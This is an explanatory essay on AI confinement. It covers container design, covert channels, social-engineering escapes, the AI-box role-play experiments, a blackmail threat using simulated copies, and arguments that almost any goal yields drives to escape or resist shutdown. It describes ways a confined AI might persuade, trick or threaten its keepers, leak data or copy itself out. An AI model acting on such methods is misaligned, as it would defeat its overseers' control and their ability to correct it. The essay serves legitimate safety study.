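# How a confined AI might escape through its keepers, including by having its own hardware destroyed, and how designers have tried to prevent it

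## What a confined AI is, and what would count as its escape

A confined AI, or boxed AI, runs inside an environment meant to stop it from affecting the outside world except through channels its operators have approved. People have proposed such environments for dangerous AI systems since the 1980s, and critics have replied that a capable enough system would persuade, trick or pressure people into letting it out. LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much of this argument, describes two challenges: keeping the system from interacting with the world, and keeping it from convincing its operators to release it. For decades the argument was about hypothetical systems, but in 2026 AI agents got out of test environments at AI companies, so there is now some real evidence.

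Developers usually confine a system to test it. They cannot find out how an unfamiliar program behaves without running it, and if the program is capable enough, running it is itself risky. In *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016), Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy point out that the tests that would show whether testing is safe may be unsafe themselves. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system that can do most intellectual tasks about as well as a person.) The same three researchers call containment a stopgap in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017). They think a well-designed system would not need confinement, but experience with software suggests that nobody gets the design right on the first try. Others have hoped to use a system while it stays confined, typically as an oracle AI, which only answers questions.

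### The parts of a container

The container is all the hardware, software and rules that confine the AI. A simple one might be a locked room with a computer that runs the AI program and has no network connection. Staff carry data in on a disk and read the program's answers off a screen, and these are the approved input and output channels. A second computer, which the program cannot alter, records what the first one does and raises an alarm if something looks wrong. The room also has an off switch on the wall.

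A keeper is any person who can talk to the system, release it, move it, repair it or shut it down. In the AI-box experiments, a role-playing game, one person plays the machine and another plays its only keeper, the "gatekeeper". A real laboratory has more keepers, including the researcher at the screen and the technician who replaces a failed fan.

*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) proposes a much stronger container with the same parts under different names. It calls any channel that carries the model's inputs or outputs a "port", and requires the container to watch and control every port. The model and the supervising software run on separate processors, and no wire leads from the model's processors to the supervisor's memory. A detector looks for misbehaviour. Human administrators vote on important decisions, because each is only partly trusted. If all this fails, physical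 measures range from devices that disconnect the network cables to flooding the data centre. Most testing today relies on a far lighter software container, called a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on an ordinary computer.

An AI may need to be confined even if it has an off switch. Babcock and colleagues argue that a system that understands its situation could find ways around the switch. They are replying to commentators who take comfort in the fact that anyone can interrupt an AI program by cutting the power.

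### Programs, copies and machines

A modern AI system is built around a model. Models of the same design differ in their weights, the very large set of numbers that training has fixed. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) counts the weights as part of the model, but treats the standing instructions and databases that a company attaches to it as part of the wider system. The glossary in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) instead defines an "AI system" as the software plus its hardware, including cameras and screens, and calls the software alone "the AI itself". Both usages are acceptable, but people arguing about whether someone has switched off "the AI" can badly misunderstand each other if one means the software and the other means the hardware.

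An AI's software can easily be separated from the machine that confines it. Operators can pause a program, save its state and restart it on another machine, or run many copies at once. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) points out that even a single conversation with a language model can move among chips in different data centres.

Suppose a program runs on one machine in a locked laboratory, and every midnight the staff save its complete state to a backup disk in a nearby safe. On Wednesday afternoon a fire destroys the machine. The program stops running, but if the backup survives, the staff can restart it on a new machine from its midnight state, losing only what it did and stored on Wednesday. If the fire also destroys the backup, they have nothing to restart. But suppose there is also a copy on a rented server in another city, made a week earlier without permission.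 Then even if the fire destroys both the machine and the backup, a week-old version of the program still exists where its keepers can't shut it down.

Destroying a machine ends a program only if no copy or successor exists. A successor might be a replacement that the developers train to do the same job, or a different program that the first one wrote. *Guillotine* distinguishes shutting a model down temporarily from destroying it permanently. Flooding a data centre destroys a program permanently only if every copy was in the building, and in practice copies are normal. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), the AI company Anthropic promises to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring retired models back. Scott Aaronson discusses the moral importance of copies in *The Ghost in the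 Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), using the example of emulated human brains. In his view, deleting one copy among several is at worst something like property damage, while deleting the last is an irreplaceable loss.

It is harder to say whether a copy is the same agent as the original. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that a user's conversation partner is neither the abstract model nor a piece of hardware, and is best understood as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation. For related reasons, Arbel and colleagues doubt that copying the weights out would always count as an escape by the relevant agent. The agent may consist partly of memories and context that stay behind. It may also have goals that only its own success can satisfy, just as a climber's wish to reach a summit is not met when a friend gets there. They also compare stored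 weights to "DNA in a test tube", because weights do nothing until somebody runs them.

These doubts bear on whether a system would have any reason to copy itself. They matter much less to the keepers, who have lost control of something either way. Escape therefore has a broad meaning here. It is any unauthorised influence on the outside world, which includes copying the program out, even if nobody has yet run the copy, and does not require the machine itself to move. It can be hard to tell which influence is unauthorised. An oracle's answers are authorised, and so is the influence they have when a person acts on them. That influence becomes unauthorised when it goes beyond what the keepers meant to permit, for example when a useful blueprint has a second function that nobody asked for. Physical barriers cannot enforce this limit, because it depends on what the keepers understood.

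### Three ways out

A confined AI could escape by exploiting faults in the software. Babcock and colleagues imagine a very capable program whose only aim is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code. A program that found the same bugs could set its score to the largest number the game can store. If a flaw in the surrounding software allowed an even larger number, the program would have reason to exploit that too, and would then be running code on the host computer. It could do all this without being hostile to its keepers or even knowing they exist. Such flaws are realistic. When the researchers searched a public database of security holes for their *Guidelines*, they found that every major sandboxing product they looked at had had critical ones discovered within the previous two years.

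A second kind of route is the covert channel, a path by which information leaves a system although nobody built it for communication. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, gives an example from the computer scientist Butler Lampson. A program processes a customer's confidential data and then issues a bill whose exact amount encodes some of the data for whoever receives the bill. A confined AI might do something similar by varying its computation so that the machine's power consumption forms a pattern, or by hiding a message in an image. Where designers cannot remove such channels, they have generally tried to make them narrow. Schroeder de Witt objects that a narrow channel may still do great harm. One bit is enough if the sender and receiver already know which fact is worth passing on, such as whether a person has a particular diagnosis.

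The remaining escape route is through people, and it is the main subject of what follows. Social engineering means getting past a security measure by manipulating the people who operate it. Stuart Armstrong's *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* argues that a well-designed physical box would leave an oracle no other way out. The record of security holes makes that claim optimistic, but even if engineers could close every hole, this route would remain. A container that never gave anyone any output would be safe but useless, so someone has to read the output, and reading it may influence what they do.

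The plainest way a keeper might help a confined AI escape is to knowingly give it access to the outside. Babcock and colleagues noted in 2016 that an employee might do this unprompted, for ideological reasons. The other routes look more like ordinary work. A keeper might connect the machine to something, and Babcock and colleagues observed that developers working on isolated computers may create unintended connections to get round a technical problem. A keeper might also build or run something the system has described, while the program itself stays where it is. Armstrong worries that such advice could produce brilliant technology with "poison pills" that nobody can detect. The hardware might be moved to a building with different guards and wiring, or opened for repair. For repairs, Mickens and colleagues ask for tamper-evident hardware and periodic human inspections, in case a model manipulates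 technicians into bypassing the sandbox or installing additional equipment. Finally, a keeper might destroy the machine, which may still be an escape if a copy or successor exists elsewhere, a possibility that writers have discussed since 2014.

The keeper must understand what is happening only in the case of release. The *Guidelines* warn that the actions that free a system can look harmless or unrelated, especially to people who do not understand why plugging something in matters. The *Guidelines* also say that very few people need to deal with the system directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. This seems right for the researchers who converse with the system, but it is less convincing for electricians, removal crews and repair technicians, who may never communicate with it and whom nobody thinks of as guards.

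### Whether it would leave, and whether anyone could hold it

Much of the argument about motives relies on the utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number. The agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. Suppose an agent's function gives 10 to "the proof is found" and 0 to everything else. If its machine runs all week, it has an 80 per cent chance of finding the proof, for an average of 8. If the keepers switch it off on Wednesday, the chance falls to 30 per cent and the average to 3. Although the function does not mention being switched off, the agent's average is 5 higher if the machine stays on. Staying on is therefore an instrumental goal, one pursued because it helps to reach another goal. From 2008 onwards, several writers argued that almost any final goal would produce similar instrumental goals, including escape from confinement.

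Nobody has written a simple function of this sort into today's language models. Arbel and colleagues describe the models' objectives as the product of several rounds of training, instructions and accumulated memory, a mixture that no human fully controls or observes. Saying that such a system "wants" to leave therefore means that it picks the actions that lead out of confinement across varied circumstances, and implies nothing about feelings.

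Keepers who suspect such behaviour can set a tripwire, a hidden check that halts the system when it does something forbidden. The *Guidelines* distinguish tripwires that check the content of a program's plans, such as an intention to deceive its developers, from those that check only how it runs, such as a sign that it has altered its own code. Checking plans would be more informative, but the designer must know how the program represents them. Both kinds still depend on the keepers, because developers may ignore or disable a tripwire after enough false alarms.

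Work on confinement has addressed two questions, whether a system would want to leave and whether its keepers could hold it. Both of LessWrong's challenges concern the second. Answering one question doesn't answer the other, since the *Mario* program gets out without any aim that concerns the outside world, and a system with every reason to leave may lack the skill. Designers have therefore worked on both, some building stronger containers and others trying to shape a system's goals so that it has nothing to gain by leaving. Armstrong expected more from shaping goals, because he thought people probably already had a good idea of how to confine a machine physically. Babcock and colleagues later found security holes in every major sandboxing product they checked, which makes it hard to extend that confidence to software.

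## 1973 to 1993: The first proposals to confine programs and thinking machines

Work on confinement began with a privacy problem. In the early 1970s, many people would share one large computer, and a customer might need to run confidential data through someone else's program. The operating system could already stop that program from opening files without permission. But the customer had to give it some data, and Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how to stop the program from passing that data to its owner. He saw more hope of a technical safeguard against leaks than against bad work, but a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a customer who gets wrong answers can use them as evidence to ask for compensation.

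Lampson numbered his examples of leaks from 0 to 6. The confined program might keep the data in memory until its owner next calls it. It might write them to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before the program finishes. It might send a message to another program that the owner is running, or encode some of the data in the bill, which the owner has to see. Leak 5 uses the locks that stop one program from reading a file while another writes to it. When the owner's program tries to open a file, it gets an error only if the confined program is holding that file open. This sends one bit, and the confined program can send a stream of bits if the two programs use two more files to stay in step.

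In leak 6, which doesn't need files, the confined program varies how much it calculates and how much it uses the disk, and the owner's program measures how fast the computer is running. Other people's work makes this signal noisy, but information theory provides codes that get a message through reliably however faint the signal is, as long as it isn't zero. The rate may be very low, but even one bit a minute would be enough to send a sixteen-digit card number in 54 minutes.

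Lampson sorted the leaks into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which he defined as "those not intended for information transfer at all". Only leak 6 is covert by this definition. Later writers often use the term more loosely to include the coded bill as well.

Lampson's rules assume that a confined program keeps no memory from one call to the next. Given that, one rule would be enough: the program may not call any other program. He named this total isolation but dismissed it as "quite impractical", because even an innocent-looking request to the supervisor, the core of the operating system, can carry a leak. He therefore allowed a confined program to call others if they are also confined or the customer trusts them. The supervisor has to be trustworthy, so its designers must find and block every channel it offers, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method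 would find them all. For the legitimate and covert channels he proposed masking, in which the customer decides what goes into them. The customer works out the bill from published prices, much as a company does with a purchase order. The supervisor holds the program to an agreed pattern of computer use, if necessary by slowing it down or adding pointless disk reads.

Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little loss of speed, but that closing the covert ones seemed to carry an unreasonable penalty, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. One idea was to show each program a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity. It was unclear whether that could work, since the computer's users could still sense real time. Lampson's own, less demanding alternative was to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

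The danger in Lampson's note is a dishonest owner who uses the program as a tool, not an intelligent program. Roman Yampolskiy applied the note's definition to AI in 2012, but it fits imperfectly. Lampson's rules let a confined program tell its customer anything and only stop it from telling anyone else. When the program is an AI, the customer is its keeper, so the AI could use this open channel to persuade the keeper to release it. Masking does not help either. It works for a bill, which the customer can calculate in advance, but keepers who could work out an oracle's answers in advance would not need the oracle.

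### Off switches and docile machines

Alan Turing and I. J. Good both wrote about machines cleverer than people well before 1973, but neither proposed a way to confine them. In a BBC radio talk of 15 May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing supposed that people might keep such machines in a subservient position by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He mentioned this only in passing, while arguing that even then we should feel "greatly humbled" as a species, and he did not discuss whether the switch would keep working. His lecture to a Manchester society at about the same time, *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, was less reassuring. He said that thinking machines would probably soon outstrip human powers, that they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. The two talks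 suggest that he didn't see the off switch as a lasting answer, though he never said so.

Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing during the war, was more concerned with what the machines would aim at. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he predicted that a good enough machine would design better ones, in an "explosion" that might lead to Utopia or to human extermination. He thought the important thing was to "give them the aim of serving human beings".

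Three years later Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined machines that would solve scientific problems and make political and economic suggestions. He called them oracles, and thought there should eventually be only one, under the control of the United Nations, since several might come into conflict. He did not say what the control would consist of. He mentioned boxes only as a way to impress people, expecting the suggestions to be effective if they were sensible and came in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He also supposed that if America and Russia each built a machine, the two machines would meet at a summit, perhaps by satellite, and decide to connect themselves into one. Good saw this as a possible route to world government, though someone designing a container for such machines would call it an escape.

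He did see that a machine's interests might conflict with its makers' plans. A selfish machine might not wish to design a better one to replace it, so he suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This offers little protection, because it removes the machine's objection by giving it more power.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo points out that people who quote this sentence often leave out the proviso. The proviso is awkward because keepers most need the instructions if the machine isn't docile, and they can't trust instructions from such a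 machine.

### Drexler's sealed laboratory

In *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler (1986) proposed a container for microscopic machines rather than for minds. He expected engineers to build "assemblers", machines that could put objects together from atoms, including copies of themselves. He worried that dangerous replicators might get loose by accident or be used as weapons. To keep early experiments safe, he suggested a sealed assembler lab, a tiny closed space in which researchers could work with assemblers freely.

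The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse*, a chapter from a later book on nanotechnology, gives the physical reasoning. A few cubic microns, far less than a speck of dust, would make a large laboratory, because a single cubic micron has room for millions of components. To a device a micron across, a wall one centimetre thick is like a wall kilometres thick to a person. A spark of static electricity could burn up such a device in an instant, so if something goes wrong, the keepers can destroy the contents before they get through the wall.

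Drexler's sealed laboratory for assemblers is an early design in which destroying the hardware protects everyone outside. This makes sense for assemblers because the danger is a physical object. If a replicator burns, its design may survive in somebody's notes, but the notes can't replicate. Destroying the hardware that runs a program achieves much less if a copy exists elsewhere. Drexler touches on this difference when he explains why governments could not verify a ban on these technologies: dangerous replicators would be microscopic, and "AI software will be intangible". He does not apply the point to sealed laboratories. Writers who later imagined placing explosives around an AI also had to consider what the AI would think of the explosives, which isn't an issue with assemblers.

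In the book's strategy, the sealed labs, along with deliberately limited assemblers and secrecy about the early work, are supposed to prevent disasters only until engineers can build "active shields", automatic defences that protect people without threatening anyone. Engineers would use AI to design the shields. Drexler argues that if the leading countries had automated engineering systems that worked a million times faster than human engineers, they could do a million years' worth of engineering in one year. He also thinks that AI systems could control other AI systems.

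The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge put the two ideas together in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He credited Drexler with the view that people could confine superhuman machines, examine their results and use them safely, and he called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

The caution depends on people examining what comes out, which would be hard given Drexler's own figures. Suppose that people can check a design a hundred times faster than they could have produced it. Even if the million years of engineering were the work of only one engineer, a team of a thousand would need ten years to check it all. They could check a sample or have other AI systems do the checking, but safety would then depend on the sample or those systems instead.

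### Vinge's fast prisoner

Vinge thought confinement was "intrinsically impractical". He asks the reader to imagine being a prisoner at home, with limited data access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly. He says there is little doubt that over some years of your own time you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. Drexler had already used the same factor of a million for his engineering systems, and Good had guessed in 1962 that electronic components would run about a million times as fast as neurons.

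Five years is about 158 million seconds, so at this ratio the prisoner can think for five years in 158 seconds of the masters' time. A keeper who leaves for a few minutes gives the prisoner more than five years to plan, and an eight-hour shift gives the prisoner more than nine hundred years.

But the prisoner can learn little about the masters in those years. If a keeper needs thirty seconds to read a message and type a reply, the prisoner gets about five replies in five years, each nearly a year after the last, and has nothing new to observe in between. Without evidence, no one can work out a guard's name or a building's wiring, however long they think. The prisoner also has to get any plan to the people who are supposed to carry it out. I think these difficulties are easy to miss in Vinge's example because the prisoner is "you", and you lived outside before you were confined, so you already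 know about locks, money and how people respond to flattery. A machine knows such things only if its makers gave it the means to learn them.

Giving advice can provide a confined system with information about its keepers and influence over what they do, which speed alone does not. The keepers have to describe their problem to get help, and the system can learn something from the description about what they know and want. They then act on its answer. For example, a company that wants to cut its laboratory's electricity bill has to describe the building, and may then rewire it according to the system's plan. Speed becomes important at this point, because the system can compare a vast number of plans before it offers one.

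The keepers can reduce this advantage. A program is easier to pause than a human prisoner, so they can stop it after every answer and study a few pages for a month while no time passes for the system. They can also limit how long it runs before it answers. But waiting does not give them the ability to see what is wrong with an answer. Some answers are easy to check. If the system finds the factors of a very large number, anyone with a computer can multiply them. A wiring plan is harder to check, because a connection may be harmless by itself but dangerous together with one that somebody made last year.

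Vinge therefore has to assume that the system would use its advice to get out, that it knows enough about people and their buildings to do so, and that the keepers will act on advice they don't fully understand. The last assumption is easy to accept, since people mostly want advice about things they can't work out for themselves. The other two depend on how the system was built, so Vinge's "intrinsically" is too strong. Defenders of confinement have to assume that keepers will ask only questions whose answers they can check, and that they will have time to go slowly. Drexler wanted the leading countries to keep a comfortable lead so that they could proceed with caution. But Drexler also warns in the same chapter that with advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal", and keepers who believed that would find it hard to take a month to check one answer.

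## From 2002: The AI-box experiments, in which a person plays the machine

Vinge's prisoner gets free because its masters follow its advice without seeing where it leads. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, claimed that a machine much cleverer than people could persuade a keeper to knowingly let it out. His opponents found this absurd, since a keeper can always say no. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to a mailing list, presents the disagreement as a short dialogue. One speaker wants to keep the AI in sealed hardware with a single channel to its programmers. The other replies that securing the box won't help, because "humans are not secure". The first still can't imagine anything that would change their mind, so the second offers to play the machine and try.

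### The rules of the game

The two players talk only by text, in a private chat channel, for at least two hours. The keeper may decide beforehand to believe anything, as strongly as they like. If the keeper has not released the machine by the end, the person playing it pays the keeper a small sum. The sum was $10 in March 2002, when Yudkowsky played against Nathan Russell, and $20 in July, when he played against David McFadzean. Both keepers let him out. He then wrote a protocol for repeating the experiment.

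Under the protocol, the machine wins only if the keeper knowingly and voluntarily releases it. Tricking the keeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. Persuading the keeper to accept plans for a dangerous device or to allow a limited internet connection doesn't count either, although a real system would by then have escaped. The game therefore tests the most obvious way to escape through people and leaves out subtler ones, which a real machine would probably find easier.

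The AI player may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats. The keeper may resist with good arguments, bad arguments or flat refusal, and may drop out of character. But the keeper may not avoid the conversation by demanding things that can't be acted out in a chat. If the keeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player can say that it has supplied one. If the keeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can say that the week has passed. This rule keeps the game going but removes time to think, one of a real keeper's best defences. A reader of *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, a losing player's report, said that with an actual AI they would think overnight and consult other people.

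Another rule bars the keeper from threatening to destroy the AI's hardware if it argues for its freedom, at least until the minimum time is up. The rule comes from Yudkowsky's protocol, and later summaries such as *AI-Box Experiment* repeat it. The protocol gives it as an example of a more general rule that the machine can't lose before its time runs out unless the AI player concedes. Otherwise, a keeper could open with the threat, and an AI player who stayed in character might have to keep quiet for two hours. The keeper would then win without hearing any arguments. The rule was meant only for the game, and a laboratory might sensibly switch a system off the first time it asks for release. The rule also assumes that the machine would mind losing its hardware, which later writers questioned.

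Neither player may reveal anything but the outcome unless both agree. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that he didn't want people to read a transcript and say the arguments wouldn't have convinced them. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", comparing his arguments to the password that gives complete control of a computer.

### Who let the machine out

Yudkowsky later played three more games, against people who offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. He had won both of his early games, which were for small sums. The larger sums may have made the later keepers more stubborn, but five games are too few to tell. If his three wins had fallen at random among the five games, he would have won both early games three times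 in ten. The later keepers also differed from the early ones in that they struck him as curious, rather than sincerely convinced that no machine could persuade them.

Justin Corwin played the machine in 26 games with no time limit. According to the AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, he approached his keepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky played against people who had come to him. Many of Corwin's keepers let him out, but not all. Choosing whom to approach meant he did not have to rely on people eager to prove a point, but the unlimited time gave him an advantage that Yudkowsky did not have.

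The best-documented series belongs to a LessWrong user called Tuxedage, who lost as the machine in January 2013 but came away convinced that winning was "ridiculously easy". Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports one win as keeper and one as the machine that September. For the second game, Tuxedage had tightened the rules so that the keeper had to consider each message and could not browse the web or answer everything with one letter. The keeper, SoundLogic, had wanted to play because they couldn't imagine which arguments might move them. When a reader later asked whether SoundLogic stood by the release, the answer was no, but SoundLogic didn't think it had been a spur-of-the-moment lapse either. The state of mind had lasted quite a while, and a real keeper would need to be in it only long enough to release the AI.

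*AI Box Experiment Update #3* describes how Tuxedage then accepted the two highest bids for further games as the machine and lost both. The game against a keeper called Alexei lasted two and a half hours and ran to about 13,000 words. The other, against an anonymous keeper, lasted five hours and ran to 17,000 words. Beforehand, Tuxedage had put the chance of winning at 90 and 85 per cent, while the keepers had put it at 2 per cent and under 1 per cent. After winning, the keepers put Tuxedage's chance of beating an average person at 80 and 90 per cent. Tuxedage gives an overall record of three wins and three losses, which seems to include games as keeper, because the posts describe only one win in four games as the machine.

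The AI player normally decides what is true in the imagined world, but Alexei had asked for the keeper to have that power. If Tuxedage argued that 150,000 people would die for every day of confinement, Alexei could reply that in this world nobody dies. Tuxedage agreed to the change and later counted this as a mistake.

In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch (2024) describes a game between two people who lived together and typed from separate rooms. Datawitch had thought it impossible to lose to anyone of roughly equal ability. No money was at stake, and Datawitch let the AI out after about four hours.

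### What a release proves

When a list member asked what the game was supposed to prove, Yudkowsky answered that some people say nothing could convince them if they didn't want to be convinced, and the game shows that they are wrong. It doesn't have to be fair to show this. Yudkowsky pointed out that if the machine's side had proved to have no chance, that would also have answered the question. His defenders add that one success refutes "nobody could persuade me", especially when the persuader is only human.

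Strictly, it refutes that claim only for the person who lost, and someone who has never played can still make it. But people usually make the claim because they can't think of an argument that would work on them, and SoundLogic couldn't think of one either. Alexei, who won, concluded that trying to think of such an argument is a terrible way to estimate how persuadable you are.

*About the AI box experiment*, a critique from 2011, objects that Yudkowsky showed only that he could get someone to post a message saying they had let him out. A player releases nothing and may have reasons to concede that a real keeper would lack, such as wanting the public to take the dangers of AI seriously. Yudkowsky guarded against cheating by counting a win for the machine only if the keeper announced it. This rule stops the AI player from falsely claiming a win, but the two players could still agree to deceive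 the public. Outsiders read the logs of two of Tuxedage's games and confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, which makes fraud less likely. But people who haven't read the logs still can't tell whether the winning argument would have worked on a keeper who believed the machine was real.

It is also impossible to work out from these games how often keepers give in, because the players volunteered and many of them already cared about AI risk. Keepers who win easily may not bother to write about it, as one such keeper remarked under Datawitch's post. Another reader offered to play as keeper for at least $10,000 of their own money against $1,000 of the AI player's, and predicted that nobody would accept. At those odds, an AI player who cares only about the money should accept if they think their chance of winning is better than one in eleven.

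The game's low stakes probably make release easier, because the keeper knows that the world won't end. Datawitch replied that the AI player also has large handicaps, because a person of ordinary intelligence has only an evening, while a superhuman machine might talk to its keeper for eight hours every day. Both points seem right, and nobody knows which effect is larger. The games do give a laboratory good reason not to rely on one employee's confidence that they would refuse to let an AI out.

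### Kinds of appeal

Although most transcripts are secret, players' accounts and published arguments give a fair idea of what a machine might try. The simplest appeal is an offer. The AI Alignment Forum lists wealth and power for whoever opens the door, and cures for all diseases. But neither side can hold the other to a bargain. A keeper who receives the cure can keep the door shut, and a machine that is already out has no need to provide it. One of Tuxedage's readers called this an impasse. The machine can avoid having to provide the cure first by claiming that it needs outside resources to find it, but the keeper must still trust it to do what it promised.

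The AI player can also make a moral appeal without offering a bargain. In 2015 two players published the log of a game that the AI player won, with one gap reconstructed from memory. The keeper had estimated the AI player's chance of winning at zero and spent most of the session asking it questions to use up the time. The AI player said that confinement was cruel and might eventually make it useless. It then worried that the keepers might already have restored it from a backup, perhaps many times, without its remembering, and begged to be told that it was the first version. The keeper let it out after two hours and 32 minutes. A friend who checked the log accepted the result but noted that the players' prior agreement that competent people had built the machine may have helped the AI player. The appeal also depends on the keeper believing that the machine can suffer, which is easier when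 a person plays the machine.

In other appeals, the machine argues that confinement is pointless because someone else will soon build a similar machine and release it, so the keeper might as well release this one while they still have some control. This argument holds only if the machine is safer than its future rivals, which the keeper doesn't know. In a variant on the Forum's list, the machine predicts a disaster, waits for it to happen and then claims it could have prevented the disaster. A correct forecast is good evidence of the machine's knowledge but provides little evidence of what it would do once free.

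A machine might instead build trust slowly. Tuxedage planned the order of arguments in advance and saved one for last because it would work only once the keeper was absorbed in the story. Two hours is very little time to build trust. A useful system could spend months giving honest answers before it asked for anything, and its good record would be a real reason to trust it. Before 2022, designers tried to limit the problem by narrowing what a machine could say. Since then, researchers have tested whether language models put pressure on people at all.

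The machine could also play its keepers against each other, for example by telling each what the others supposedly think, or it could look for the most sympathetic one. The games can't show how well this works, because in them a single keeper decides whether to release the machine. Forum readers have suggested using several keepers, including a hidden one who only reads the transcripts. Whether extra keepers help depends on how many must agree to a release. Suppose each of three keepers has a 10 per cent chance of giving in, independently of the others. If all three must agree, the chance of release is 0.1 per cent, but if any one of them can act alone, it is about 27 per cent. The first figure is too low if the keepers discuss the case among themselves, because an argument that persuades one may then persuade them all.

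### The keeper who might be a copy

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 post *The AI in a box boxes you* describes a threat that a confined machine could make with only computing power. The machine tells its keeper, Dave, that if he doesn't release it, it will create several million perfect conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It will put the copies in exactly the situation he was in five minutes ago, give them the same experiences he has had since, and torture them only if they refuse to release it. Then it asks Dave how sure he is that he is outside the box.

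If there are three million copies of Dave, then 3,000,001 minds remember the same five minutes and hear the same question, and only one of them is outside. If Dave has no evidence about which one he is and divides his belief evenly among them, he gives himself about a one in three million chance of being the original. The philosopher Adam Elga had already defended this even division in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*. Elga's villain learns that someone has made a duplicate of him and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes, with some discomfort, that the villain ought to surrender.

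Dave may doubt that the copies exist. If he gives the machine's story a 1 per cent chance, his chance of being a copy is 1 per cent of 3,000,000/3,000,001, or just under 1 per cent. With only 99 copies it would be 0.99 per cent, so adding millions more barely raises it. (On a rival view, a hypothesis becomes more probable the more observers it puts in your position, so even a 1 per cent suspicion makes Dave almost certain that he is a copy.) One per cent is still alarming, because a 1 per cent chance of a thousand years of torture is ten years on average. A copy that says yes saves itself without releasing the machine. But the original can't tell that he isn't a copy, so if he reasons selfishly he also says yes and releases the machine.

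Some readers replied that a machine with only a text terminal could never learn enough about Dave to copy him. That may not matter, since a copy with the wrong memories would have nothing to compare them with. The hardware's limits are a better objection. Even if the machine thinks a million times faster than a person, as Vinge imagined, it needs nearly nine hours to put one copy through a thousand years. Dave can refuse and cut the power within seconds, which would cut the torture short unless the machine is much faster than that or is also running somewhere else. But he is relying on what he knows about the hardware, and if he is a copy, the machine may have supplied that knowledge.

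Yudkowsky replied in the discussion that he always presses the reset button in such situations and so would never find himself in one. A machine that could simulate him well enough to make the threat would also foresee the reset and have no reason to threaten him. He thought the right rule was to ignore blackmail but accept offers that benefit both sides, though he wasn't sure how to derive it from a theory of rational choice.

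The policy can work even if the keeper sometimes gives in. Suppose the machine values release at 100, staying quietly in its box at 0, and being switched off at minus 20. If the keeper gives in to threats one time in ten, a threat is worth minus 8 on average (10 minus 18), so the machine does better to keep quiet. It gains by threatening only if the keeper gives in more than one time in six.

Critics of the policy answer that the machine could commit itself too. If it has resolved to threaten every keeper regardless of how they are likely to respond, their firmness no longer deters it, so each side would want to commit first. A person also can't prove a commitment by showing source code, and may break it when frightened. And it can be hard to distinguish blackmail from trade. If the machine were already hurting simulated people for its own reasons, an offer to stop would be a trade.

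A laboratory can avoid much of this difficulty by deciding beforehand that any threat leads to a shutdown and giving the switch to someone who isn't in the conversation. The threat is a strong reason to shut the machine down. Armstrong adds a version in which Dave knows from the machine's design that it is trustworthy, but that makes matters worse, because a trustworthy machine would carry out a threat to torture millions of people. The shutdown rule would not have helped the keeper in the 2015 game, because that prisoner only pleaded.

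## From 2008: The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to escape

The people who played the machine in the AI-box games tried to get out because that was how they could win. A real program would need some other reason. Its makers might have given it a hostile goal, by mistake or on purpose. But from 2008 onwards several writers argued that almost any goal, even a harmless one, would give a capable program a reason to get away from its keepers.

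### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro listed several tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system, whatever its design. He called them drives, meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008, and the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), uses the example of a robot that plays chess.

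The robot's only goal is to play and win chess games. It can't play once someone turns it off, so it will try to stop people from doing that. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to take some. It also has a reason to resist being reprogrammed to play draughts, because it judges that change by its current goal and would play less chess afterwards.

*The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) states each drive as an if-then sentence, such as that if your goal is to play good chess, and copying yourself would let you play more of it, you should try to make copies. According to *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot might kill a person who keeps trying to unplug it, because a simple utility function for chess gives no negative weight to murder.

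Omohundro assumed that advanced systems would come to act as if they maximised a utility function, because inconsistent preferences are wasteful. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and never be satisfied. A system that can improve itself would have a reason to remove such faults. This pressure may be weak in practice because, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom later pointed out, an agent loses little through inconsistency if it doesn't expect to meet anyone clever enough to exploit it.

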